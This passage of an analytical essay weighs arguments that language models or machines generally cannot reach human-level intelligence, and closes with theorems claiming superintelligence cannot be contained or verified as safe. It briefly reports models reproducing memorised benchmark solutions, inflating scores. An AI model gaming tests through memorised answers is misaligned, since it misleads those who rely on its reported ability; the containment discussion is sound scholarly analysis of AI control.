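The ability to recover from errors matters even more. A person working through a calculation may make a slip, notice it two lines later and still reach the right result. Suppose a language model has a 1% chance of going off track at each token and, once off track, a 10% chance of getting back at each token. As the text gets longer, the probability that the model is on track levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. Miranda proposes testing whether a mathematical model that includes recovery or LeCun's formula better predicts how real systems' success changes with length.

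An outside checker makes recovery from errors much more reliable. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time. A checker rejects every wrong step, and the model may try each step up to three times. If the attempts are independent, all three fail once in a million cases, and the whole proof succeeds with probability 0.999. The model is still autoregressive, and its error rate per attempt is unchanged. But the checker must judge each step separately. If it could judge only complete proofs, the model would have to write about 23,000 on average to get a correct one.

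Lean can check individual steps of a proof, and programmers can test parts of a program. No comparable check exists for a historical essay or a business plan. A model can reread its own work, but it may miss the same mistake twice, so LeCun's argument is stronger for tasks like these.

Without assuming independent errors, Majumdar (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every task has a ceiling on reliability, which depends on how much of the uncertainty about the right output the available context can resolve. Writing token by token lowers the ceiling further, at a rate that depends on how closely the parts of the output are correlated. More context can close some of the gap to perfect reliability, so a system that can ask a question or look something up may do better. The rest of the gap comes from ambiguity in the task itself,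 which a human expert with the same instructions would also face.

### Another architecture

LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually. In early 2025, while chief AI scientist at Meta, he said that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as Fortune (2025) reported. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he has since left Meta to build what he calls world models at his own company, AMI Labs, and that he considers language models a dead end.

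LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). An encoder network turns what the machine observes into a compact summary. A predictor network takes this summary and a possible action, and predicts the summary of what would happen next. Because the system does not have to predict every pixel, it can ignore details that nobody could forecast, such as the movement of each leaf in the wind. To plan, it tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one it predicts will best meet its objectives.

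Errors can also accumulate in LeCun's design, because a planner that predicts many steps ahead bases each prediction on the last. The machine can recover by acting on the first part of a plan, looking at the result and planning again. This is a sensible remedy, but a language model uses much the same one when it runs a program and reads the output.

LeCun's main evidence is the gap between language and physical skill. In a speech in Seoul in October 2026, he said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He also granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). Later that month, he and Randall Balestriero released a study that they say shows a small model forming a better picture of the world than a language model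 660 times larger (Cadot, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, 2026). If the result holds up, it is a good reason to prefer their method for that kind of task, but it doesn't show that language models could never form an equally good picture.

The physicist Adam Brown, who debated LeCun, compared predicting the next token to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale produces complicated results. The Decoder reports that Brown cited models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data. These examples show that text prediction can produce more than repetition, but they come from a subject where LeCun now agrees language models excel. Guerzhoy treats LeCun's argument about world models as another claim about learnability. Sufficiently large networks can in principle represent such models, so the dispute is over whether the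 networks can learn them from text.

### What 475 researchers thought

Many people cite a survey in support of LeCun's view. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran it for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 participants, about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America (AAAI, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the survey's best-known result, that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people, since participants could skip topics. For example, just over 55% of participants answered the questions about reasoning.

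News coverage changed both the operation and the strength of the claim. In *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, Live Science replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models, a narrower category. In *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, Gizmodo wrote that scaling "will not be sufficient", which rules out an outcome that the original claim called only unlikely. Gizmodo also equated AGI with human-level intelligence, while Live Science described it as systems that learn at least as effectively as people.

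O'Donovan and colleagues published a much larger survey in March 2026, with 4,260 responses, but it does not update the result. They collected the answers in June and July 2024, before the AAAI report came out, and asked about worries and benefits rather than whether scaling would work.

### From a method's limits to dates and dangers

Fortune contrasted the AAAI survey result with forecasts by the heads of AI companies, including one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AGI might arrive as early as 2026. The survey is some evidence against any forecast that relies on scaling alone. But the question, as reported, gave no date, and people can develop new methods while scaling up old ones.

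Two researchers might each put the chance that scaling alone will produce AGI within ten years at 20%. Both would tick "unlikely", so the survey would count their answers as the same. But one might give a new idea a 50% chance of succeeding within the same ten years if scaling alone fails, while the other gives it 5%. Their overall probabilities of AGI within ten years would then be 60% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50) and 24% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05).

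"This method is not enough" implies "AGI is far away" only if no other method will be ready soon. The 76% figure does not support that time-limited exhaustiveness premise. LeCun does not hold the permanent version, that no other method will ever be ready, since he founded a company to develop another method.

The survey result does not imply low risk. Systems that are not AGI can still do harm, for instance when criminals use them. If a new method produces AGI, that AGI may be harder or easier to control than today's models. AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety sets out the argument that machines more capable than people might pursue the wrong objectives, because people find it hard to specify what they want. That argument applies to machines built by any method.

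Forlini (2026) is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun's criticism of language models can't be his whole reason for having no concerns, because he expects a different kind of machine to surpass people. He needs a separate argument that people will be able to control that machine, and the one he has offered is that engineers can build safety constraints into the objectives it plans by.

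The AAAI respondents gave their opinions on policy separately, and these can't be deduced from their answer about scaling. *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, by zohaibahd, reports that about 70% opposed halting research on AGI and 82% wanted any AGI developed by private companies to be publicly owned. O'Donovan and colleagues add that 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

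### Are 2026 systems still language models?

The leading systems of 2026 still write one token at a time, but their developers have extended them beyond text prediction. Many learn from images as well as words. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or a person scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Models also use tools, such as search engines, programs they write themselves and proof checkers.

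Bender and Koller's claim is about training, so it does not cover a model that learned from images or from scores based on whether its answers were right. It still covers a text-trained model that is given a search engine afterwards, because the search engine does not change what the model learned from. LeCun's formula applies to generating text, so learning from images does not affect it, but a tool that exposes mistakes removes one of its assumptions.

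Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of LeCun's formula, because a single invalid step in the proof's 17 million lines of Lean would have made the check fail. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrectable mistake, the formula gives about a 1 in 24 million chance that every line would be right. Claude's error rate may have been extremely low, but it is much more plausible that the system found and repaired its errors along the way.

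The proof refutes LeCun's claim if he meant that no system can produce long, correct work by generating tokens one at a time, but not if he meant only a model that writes without checking or revising. It also does not refute his remark about "just scaling up LLMs", because human-level AI includes physical skills and this system involved more than scale.

The proof does not refute Bender and Koller. Claude's training went beyond predicting text, and Lean works only on form, checking whether each step follows the rules and not what the symbols are about. The evidence that bears on their claim, such as GPT-3's arithmetic and the Othello model, comes from systems that fit its conditions much more closely. Bender and Koller can fairly call today's systems an exception, because they stated in 2020 which inputs they were leaving out.

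Suppose a critic says that language models cannot do advanced mathematics. A model with a proof checker does some, and the critic replies that this is no longer a language model. The reply becomes an evasion if the critic makes it after every success, because "language model" comes to mean "any system that has not yet succeeded". The claim is then true by definition and no longer gives a reason to expect the next system to fail.

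In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writing in Communications of the ACM, described reasoning models as the latest attempts to rescue language models from their inherent limitations, and counted the reasoning models' failures as evidence of those limitations. It is legitimate to treat reasoning models as a test of language models, but anyone who does so must also count their successes as evidence against the supposed limits. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake by calling every new component "scaling", which makes it impossible to show that scaling is insufficient.

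To be testable, a claim must state the training data, the training method, the tools and the amount of human help before the result is known. For example, someone might predict that no model trained only to predict text will, without tools, plan a robot's movements in an unfamiliar kitchen as reliably as a ten-year-old could. A success by such a model would refute the prediction, but a success by a robot that learned from video would not.

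## Two arguments that human-level AI is impossible

Bender, Koller and LeCun each criticised one way of building a machine and left others open. Two other groups of critics make much broader claims. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a proof that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition would take an astronomical amount of time and data. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI).

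Van Rooij and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system that can use any belief to solve any new problem, as they think people can. Landgrebe and Smith use it to mean a machine at least as intelligent as a human being. Both arguments start from a limit on one way of making such a machine, so both also need the premise that there is no other way to make one.

### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that thinking is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist. They ask how hard it is to find. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect any number of examples of human behaviour, all free of error and bias. Each example pairs a situation, s, with what somebody did in it, b, both written as strings of zeros and ones. Ingenia may use any method to turn the examples into a program, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

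Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Ingenia receives a limit K on the length of the program and a way to draw examples from a distribution D, which fixes how often each pair of situation and behaviour turns up. The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a random behaviour passes as human. The program has to beat that probability by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose that a person might show any of 10 behaviours out of 1,000 in each situation, and that n is 100. A random choice passes 1% of the time. With d = 1, a margin of 1/100 is enough, so the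 program only has to pass 2% of the time. Ingenia's method may fail on most attempts, as long as its probability of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

### A puzzle that looks easy

To show that no efficient method can meet even this low standard, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in the puzzle pairs a string x of n bits with a single bit y. The solver may draw as many examples as time allows, and knows that one of two cases holds:

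1. Some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The margin in the second case is negligible, about one in 10¹⁹ for n = 100 and c = 0.1. The solver only has to say which case holds. The two cases are very far apart, but in 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that the puzzle is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

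Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The solver could use it on the puzzle:

- Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, set K equal to k, and run the method to get a program.
- Test that program on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
- Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
- Answer "case 1" if the best program clearly beats 50%, and "case 2" if it doesn't.

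In case 1 a perfect program exists, so Ingenia's method will soon return a program that beats chance. In case 2 there is no such program to return. Testing the returned program takes little computation, since 40,000 fresh examples are enough to distinguish 51% accuracy from 50% with an error rate of about 2%. Running the method and testing its output would therefore solve an NP-hard puzzle quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

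Strictly, the conclusion is that no such method exists unless every problem in NP also has a fast one. Most specialists expect that some NP problems have no fast method, but *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, still treats the question as open. Relying on this unproven assumption is a minor weakness, because much of computer science depends on it too.

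### Human behaviour or any behaviour

A more serious objection comes from Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, who points out that D changes its meaning. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that an efficient process could generate, because Ingenia's method has to work on whatever examples the puzzle supplies. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on those. The order of the quantifiers matters here:

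- What the proof shows: for every efficient learning method, there is some distribution that it fails to learn.
- What the headline claims: there is one distribution, that of human behaviour, which every efficient learning method fails to learn.

The first statement doesn't imply the second, because the distribution on which a given method fails may have nothing to do with people. The first statement is also not new. Theorists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples.

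Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If "situation" means a photograph and "behaviour" means its label, the mathematics stays the same, and it would follow that learning to label ImageNet pictures is intractable. But a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The same substitution would also "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from light ones, a task that needs only an average brightness and a threshold.

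Guerzhoy compares the mistake to concluding that a particular SAT problem is hard because SAT is NP-hard in general. SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and it is easy when every condition mentions only two variables. Human behaviour is likewise a particular case with a lot of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers rarely produce random strings of letters.

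Van Rooij comes closest to replying in a remark, cited by Guerzhoy, that D is not completely arbitrary because some efficient process must be able to generate it. That restriction is too weak, because it still admits cryptographic hash functions, whose output nobody knows how to predict from examples. No one has shown that human behaviour is that hard to predict from examples.

A better defence would be that people are versatile enough to do nearly anything. With pen and paper, a patient person can follow any algorithm, including one that computes a hash function. Guerzhoy answers that the learning problem may be easy if the examples include the person's written steps, or if the data contain the program for the algorithm. Without either, the problem becomes unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. Other people could not predict those messages either, so a machine that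 failed to would be no less human-like.

Any repair of the proof would also need a mathematical definition of human behaviour. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level" has no such definition, because people differ enormously and there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way to combine the scores and no fixed limit on resources. This is as much a problem for proving that AGI is impossible as for claiming that it has arrived.

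A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions a learning method makes before it sees any data. The design of the network that learned ImageNet relied on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of a picture is worth detecting in the others. That assumption is very helpful for photographs but useless for arbitrary data. Nobody knows whether any assumptions would help as much with human behaviour in general, and Guerzhoy grants that people may never find any. He claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that machines cannot learn to behave like people.

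### What the theorem would imply about today's systems

Van Rooij and colleagues also apply their result to existing AI systems. They reason that these systems cannot have solved AI-by-Learning, because engineers built them in a feasible amount of time. In their view, the systems are at best "decoys" that are wrong in exponentially many situations, and anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it critically enough. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems decoys and say they cannot scale.

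This inference has a second gap, besides the one Guerzhoy found. The theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit, and doesn't establish how long a situation must be before the problem becomes intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that the problem may be solvable for "trivially simple situations", but they have no way to calculate which situations count as simple. The theorem's standard is also only slightly better than chance, and a language model that continues a sentence as a person might does far better than a random choice from its vocabulary. Plenty of evidence shows that such models differ from people in other ways, but it comes from experiments and doesn't depend on the theorem.

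Part of the paper argues only against the claim that AGI is inevitable and will arrive soon. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that nobody can say a search is bound to succeed unless they have a practical procedure that is sure to find the object. This is reasonable, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. But something can happen without being inevitable, so the reply doesn't rule AGI out.

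### Routes that do not start from examples

Even a repaired theorem would be operation-bounded, because it would cover only efficient methods whose sole information about people is a supply of examples of their behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia may use "any means or methods", not only machine learning, but this applies only to what Ingenia does with the examples. It does not give Ingenia a theory of how the mind works, a detailed scan of a brain, or a simulated world in which programs could compete and evolve.

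The paper is inconsistent about this limit. Early on, van Rooij and colleagues define AI-as-engineering as the attempt to create AGI through machine learning. By the end, they say they have shown that "(re)making human-like or human-level minds" is intractable, without mentioning the method. This broader claim needs the missing exhaustiveness premise, that every way of making such a mind is at least as hard as learning it from examples.

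They give two arguments that might support this premise. One is that building a human-like AI can always be described as a search through a space of possible programs. That is true, but how long a search takes depends on what the searcher knows. In Papert's example, a telephone directory is quick to search only because the names are in alphabetical order.

The other argument is about building a mind in parts. Van Rooij and colleagues say that if engineers could easily model separate abilities and join the models, they would have an easy way to model the whole mind, which would contradict the theorem. But there is a contradiction only if every part was learned from examples. If the engineers made some parts in another way, the theorem does not apply to the result, and the argument assumes the premise it was meant to support.

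The goal in AI-by-Learning is also narrower than the headline claim. A program succeeds by doing what a person might do, but a machine could match people's results without acting like them. AlphaZero, for example, became better at chess than any person without training on human games. The paper's phrase "human(-like or -level)" includes both goals, but its formal problem covers only human-like behavior.

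### The existence of human minds

In his 2026 taxonomy of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy uses the existence of human-level minds to challenge the claim that producing them is intractable for every physical process. If the Earth is a physical system that produced language-using creatures by a physical process, a defender of the claim has two possible replies. The first is that P = NP, so problems that look intractable are not. The second is that an exponentially unlikely event happened. Observers might find themselves on the one planet where it did because there would be no observers elsewhere. Guerzhoy thinks it is more sensible to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event.

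Van Rooij and colleagues could also take a simpler way out by giving up the claim that producing minds is intractable for every process and keeping the claim about learning from examples. But that claim faces a similar problem, because children learn to behave like people partly by watching and listening to them. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child's brain runs a learning method that works on human behaviour, at the level of complexity people face, within about twenty years. Children are born with a great deal of useful structure and also learn by acting, but Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same structure built in. So an efficient learner exists, and the obstacle would have to be that engineers can't find one.

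People might still fail to build human-level AI. Evolution had almost four billion years and a whole planet, and a process can be tractable in the mathematical sense while requiring far more resources than anyone has. We therefore can't infer from the existence of human minds when AGI will arrive. Their existence is evidence only against the claim that some general law of computation prevents it.

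### From complex systems to missing models

Landgrebe and Smith do not rely on a theorem about learning. Their argument is meant to cover every computer program, whatever data or theory went into it:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
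4. Intelligent behaviour depends on the working of the entire system, so a partial model will not reproduce it.
5. Therefore no computer program can produce human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term for a system that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. A complicated machine may still be what they call a logic system, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture.

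In support of the fourth step, they point out that mental illness and drugs can seriously disturb a person's behaviour by affecting only part of the brain. This shows that a human brain needs most of its parts to work properly, but not that every intelligent system needs those parts. Similarly, a bird's inability to fly with a broken wing doesn't show that flight requires feathers.

### A gamble that most players lose

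The formal core of the argument is the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth changes in each round by a factor of

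½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which is growth of 5%. But a single player who has one good round and one bad one ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum. The typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, which is a loss of about 5%.

The two averages soon differ widely. If everyone starts with £100, the average wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,150, while the typical player has about 52 pence. Only about 14% of players have more than they started with, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average. Using the average to predict one player's outcome would nearly always give a wrong answer.

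Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning rests on a similar mistake. A learning method reduces a program's average error on its training examples. Low training error predicts later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution. They argue that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and nobody can sample it adequately. Good training results therefore provide "no guarantee as to future performance".

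The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. A program could also learn the rule from one player's results over a few hundred rounds, because the multiplier follows the same probability distribution in every round, even though the player's wealth does not. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example is simple and say that real complex systems lack such regularity. If so, their argument depends on that lack of regularity, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish.

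The lack of a guarantee also does not make success impossible. People have no guarantee that their experience will prepare them for what comes next, yet they often cope. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to such situations without any preparation. They are also materialists, so on their own view a physical system can do this, and they need to show that a computer cannot.

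### Rapaport's review

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) reviews the book in detail. Rapaport is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches. He found two claims in the book that there is "only" one way to do something.

The book's engineering argument is that the only way to create technology as intelligent as people "is to create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system". Rapaport replies that AI researchers want a machine that can do what people do, but not necessarily in the same way. People fly hot-air balloons without calculating the path of every atom of gas, an example he takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek. Most AI research has never tried to copy a brain in detail, and the programs that beat the best players at chess and Go contained no model of those players' brains.

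Rapaport divides the other claim, which is about mathematics, into an "Epistemic Cannot" (no currently known mathematical method can model complex systems) and a "Logical Cannot" (no possible method can). In his view, Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first. They repeatedly write that complex systems are beyond "any known type" or "any existing form" of mathematics. They also cite the halting problem to explain what kind of impossibility they mean, but they give no proof like Turing's.

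Landgrebe and Smith did consider new mathematics, but they wrote that it would take an advance greater than the invention of calculus and that leaders in the field had ruled this out. They cited the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, which Rapaport calls an appeal to authority. He also found that one of the book's lists of existing methods was incomplete. It includes three types of logic that a computer can handle, and he names three more, one of which researchers at Buffalo had used in AI for some forty years. The omission does not damage the main argument, but it shows how hard it is to support a premise about all possible methods by listing them.

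The book compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but Landgrebe and Smith have no law comparable to those of thermodynamics. They have something closer to a definition, since the book describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough to make predictions for reliable use in technology. That definition makes the third step of their argument true automatically, but the second step, that intelligence requires such a system, then assumes most of what they want to prove. Rapaport adds that a textbook they cite on the subject describes complex systems as algorithmic.

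Rapaport's remaining objection is to the standard that Landgrebe and Smith set for machines. They say that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. They mention machines that miss a pun or respond to a desperate cry for help with a routine question. But people also miss puns and sometimes react badly in emergencies, and no human driver's reliability has been mathematically proven. Papert called this demand that machines do better than people the "superhuman human fallacy" when he found it in Dreyfus. Rapaport thinks that incomplete models may even be necessary, because a mind that tried to take everything into account would never act.

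Rapaport's review also has a weak point, which is its reading of Landgrebe and Smith's claim that the results of any approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". The more natural reading is that small errors grow with time, as they do in weather forecasts, but Rapaport takes the claim to suggest that complete models belong to NP. Growing errors make a forecast for a particular day three months ahead useless, but the same program can still produce three months of realistic weather, with storms and dry spells of the right sort. A machine that is to behave like a person needs this kind of realism, and doesn't have to predict what any actual person will say.

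Rapaport thought in 2024 that language models only looked as though they could reason and plan. He accepts that Landgrebe and Smith may have shown that statistical learning by neural networks is not enough by itself, which is a bounded claim. He compares their further conclusion, that human-level AI is impossible, to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

### Simulating a brain

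The most general reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that a computer could simulate the brain, an objection that troubled Dreyfus. The physicist David Deutsch made it precise in 1985, when he proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could do whatever the brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The first is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. That is correct, but the usual reason for doubting the principle would be a physical process that no computer can simulate, such as the one Penrose proposed, and they do not propose one.

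Their second answer is that a simulation needs the right equations and a starting state. For a human brain, the starting state includes the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and everything around the brain that affects it. They are surely right that nobody could ever measure all this. But they also write that they do not claim a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. So the obstacle is that people cannot obtain the model, which is much closer to Rapaport's Epistemic Cannot than to the halting problem. This rules out copying a brain particle by particle. To rule out AGI, they still need the premise that there is no way to arrive at a suitable program without first having a complete model of a person, but evolution produced intelligence without a model of anything.

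The third answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events, and would be no better at predicting an open environment. But a person's life is also a single course of events, and people are not good at predicting open environments either. A simulation that did only as well as the person it copied would still have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith give a better answer to another theoretical argument, which appeals to the universal approximation theorem. The theorem says that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. They point out that training may still not find the right weights, and the history of perceptrons and transformers supports them. Their other objection, that intelligent behaviour is not a fixed function because the right response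 keeps changing, is less convincing. The right response to "What did she say?" depends on what has happened before, but a function that takes the whole conversation as its input can stay fixed while its answers change.

### Benchmarks and unsolved problems

Defenders of AGI also point to rising scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of these scores are unreliable. For example, SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real problems in public software. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on this test because it had found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. When SWE-bench Pro was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. The newer test includes private code that models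 are unlikely to have seen, but Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems are also longer and harder, so memory explains only part of the gap.

Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, but the same audit also found flawed tests that make the score too low. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked.

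Landgrebe and Smith describe their thesis as "modal and universal", meaning that it covers every possible machine, and say that faulty tests cannot establish it. They do predict, however, that tests with fresh material will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". They think this is already obvious from the Apple study of reasoning models, but that study included the Tower of Hanoi, where a limit on the length of the answer is enough to explain failure with 20 disks.

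Taken literally, the prediction was false before Landgrebe and Smith made it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens, so almost every new paragraph contains sequences that no model has seen, and models routinely handle new paragraphs. Landgrebe and Smith presumably meant material that is new in substance as well as wording. Solutions to open problems are the best test of that, because they cannot be in the training data before anyone has found them. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, six weeks after Landgrebe and Smith's essay, is one of several such solutions from that year. The models had been trained on a great deal of related mathematics, just as any mathematician would have studied it, but they could not have copied the answers.

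Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has strict rules and is therefore a logic system, where they never denied that machines could do well. This would fit their main argument, which is about open-ended surroundings and which the proofs do not refute. But the prediction was only about whether the material was new and made no exception for subjects with strict rules. With that exception added, the relevant tests would be tasks such as negotiating at length with strangers or running a busy household for a month, where the situation keeps changing and no proof checker can detect the machine's mistakes.

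## Proofs that no procedure can guarantee safe or truthful AI

Van Rooij, Landgrebe and their colleagues made claims about what machines can do. Other theorems concern assurance, meaning what people can establish about a machine before they rely on it. Some rule out a general test for whether a program will ever do harm, and others a language model that is right about everything. Most are variations on Turing's halting argument, and the proofs are sound. People disagree about which systems the theorems cover and what counts as success.

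### A test for every program

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property of programs is semantic and non-trivial, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Outputs the letter X for some input" is both semantic and non-trivial. "Is less than 100 lines long" is not semantic, and an algorithm can decide it by counting lines.

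Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, proved by a short reduction that harm is undecidable too. Suppose that a program called Harm can always tell whether a program R will harm people when it runs on an input D. Now take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions:

1. Run T on I.
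2. Do something harmful.

T runs in isolation, so running it harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I, and Harm's output for HaltHarm would reveal whether T halts on I. No program can determine this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist. Much the same argument proves Rice's theorem for other properties.

Harm would have to accept every program, always answer and never be wrong. Giving up any one of these requirements makes the task possible:

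| Requirement given up | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| accept every program | correct verdicts on programs that engineers designed to be checkable |
| always answer | a checker that says "not proved" when it cannot settle a case |
| never be wrong | tests that estimate how often a program fails |

### From every program to one superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to solve the harm problem, so they conclude that containment cannot be computed.

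A theorem about all programs does not automatically apply to a single machine, so Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language includes at least one harmful operation. If the machine runs whatever program its input describes, predicting what it will do on every input is as hard as predicting every program.

A computer that runs every program it receives can simulate every Turing machine, yet it is harmless by design if it has no connection to the outside world and discards all its results. Such a computer is also useless, and Alfonseca and colleagues point out that complete isolation would sacrifice the benefits of superintelligence. Many designs are possible between that computer and an unrestricted one, however, and the theorem does not show that all of them are unpredictable.

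The definition of containment also requires that the controller never block a harmless action. A controller that blocks every doubtful action would protect people but fail this requirement. The theorem shows only that no controller can perfectly separate harmful actions from harmless ones, although the title suggests that nobody can prevent the harmful ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues thought formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program meets a specification, could not help because it works only for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation, and its input would be the state of the world. The point about language is weak, because in 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, an operating system core written in about 8,700 lines of the general-purpose language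 C, meets its specification. The point about the world is stronger, because nobody has a precise description of everything that a machine's actions might affect.

Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to suggest that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived, since no algorithm could recognise it in every program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence is probably not a semantic property. If a chatbot took a year to answer each question, few people would call it intelligent, however good the answers were. Fox makes a similar objection about containment, because two programs can give the same outputs even if only one exposes secret information while it runs.

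Rice's theorem does not cover properties like these, but they may still be undecidable. Fox proves that some non-semantic properties are undecidable and suspects that containment is one of them. The HaltHarm argument does not depend on Rice's theorem, so the objection weakens the claim about recognising intelligence more than the result about harm.

### Forty kinds of impossibility

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected more than forty results and conjectures of this sort and sorted them by mechanism:

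| Mechanism | Source of the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | proof cannot settle every question | no algorithm recognises every harmful program |
| Indistinguishability | different causes produce the same data | behaviour alone does not reveal people's preferences, since they may pursue them badly |
| Induction | limited experience fits many rules | no learning method does better than the rest on average over all possible problems |
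| Trade-offs | requirements conflict | no voting system meets all of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions |
| Intractability | a solution takes too much time or memory | a network with few layers may need exponentially many units to match a deeper one |

The survey also records whether anyone has proved each result. It lists Goodhart's law (a measure of success becomes unreliable once people aim at it) as unproved. It describes Yampolskiy's own theorem, that people cannot control advanced AI, as proved only "under degenerate conditions". The same proof would show that people cannot fully control themselves, which suggests its definition of control is too strict.

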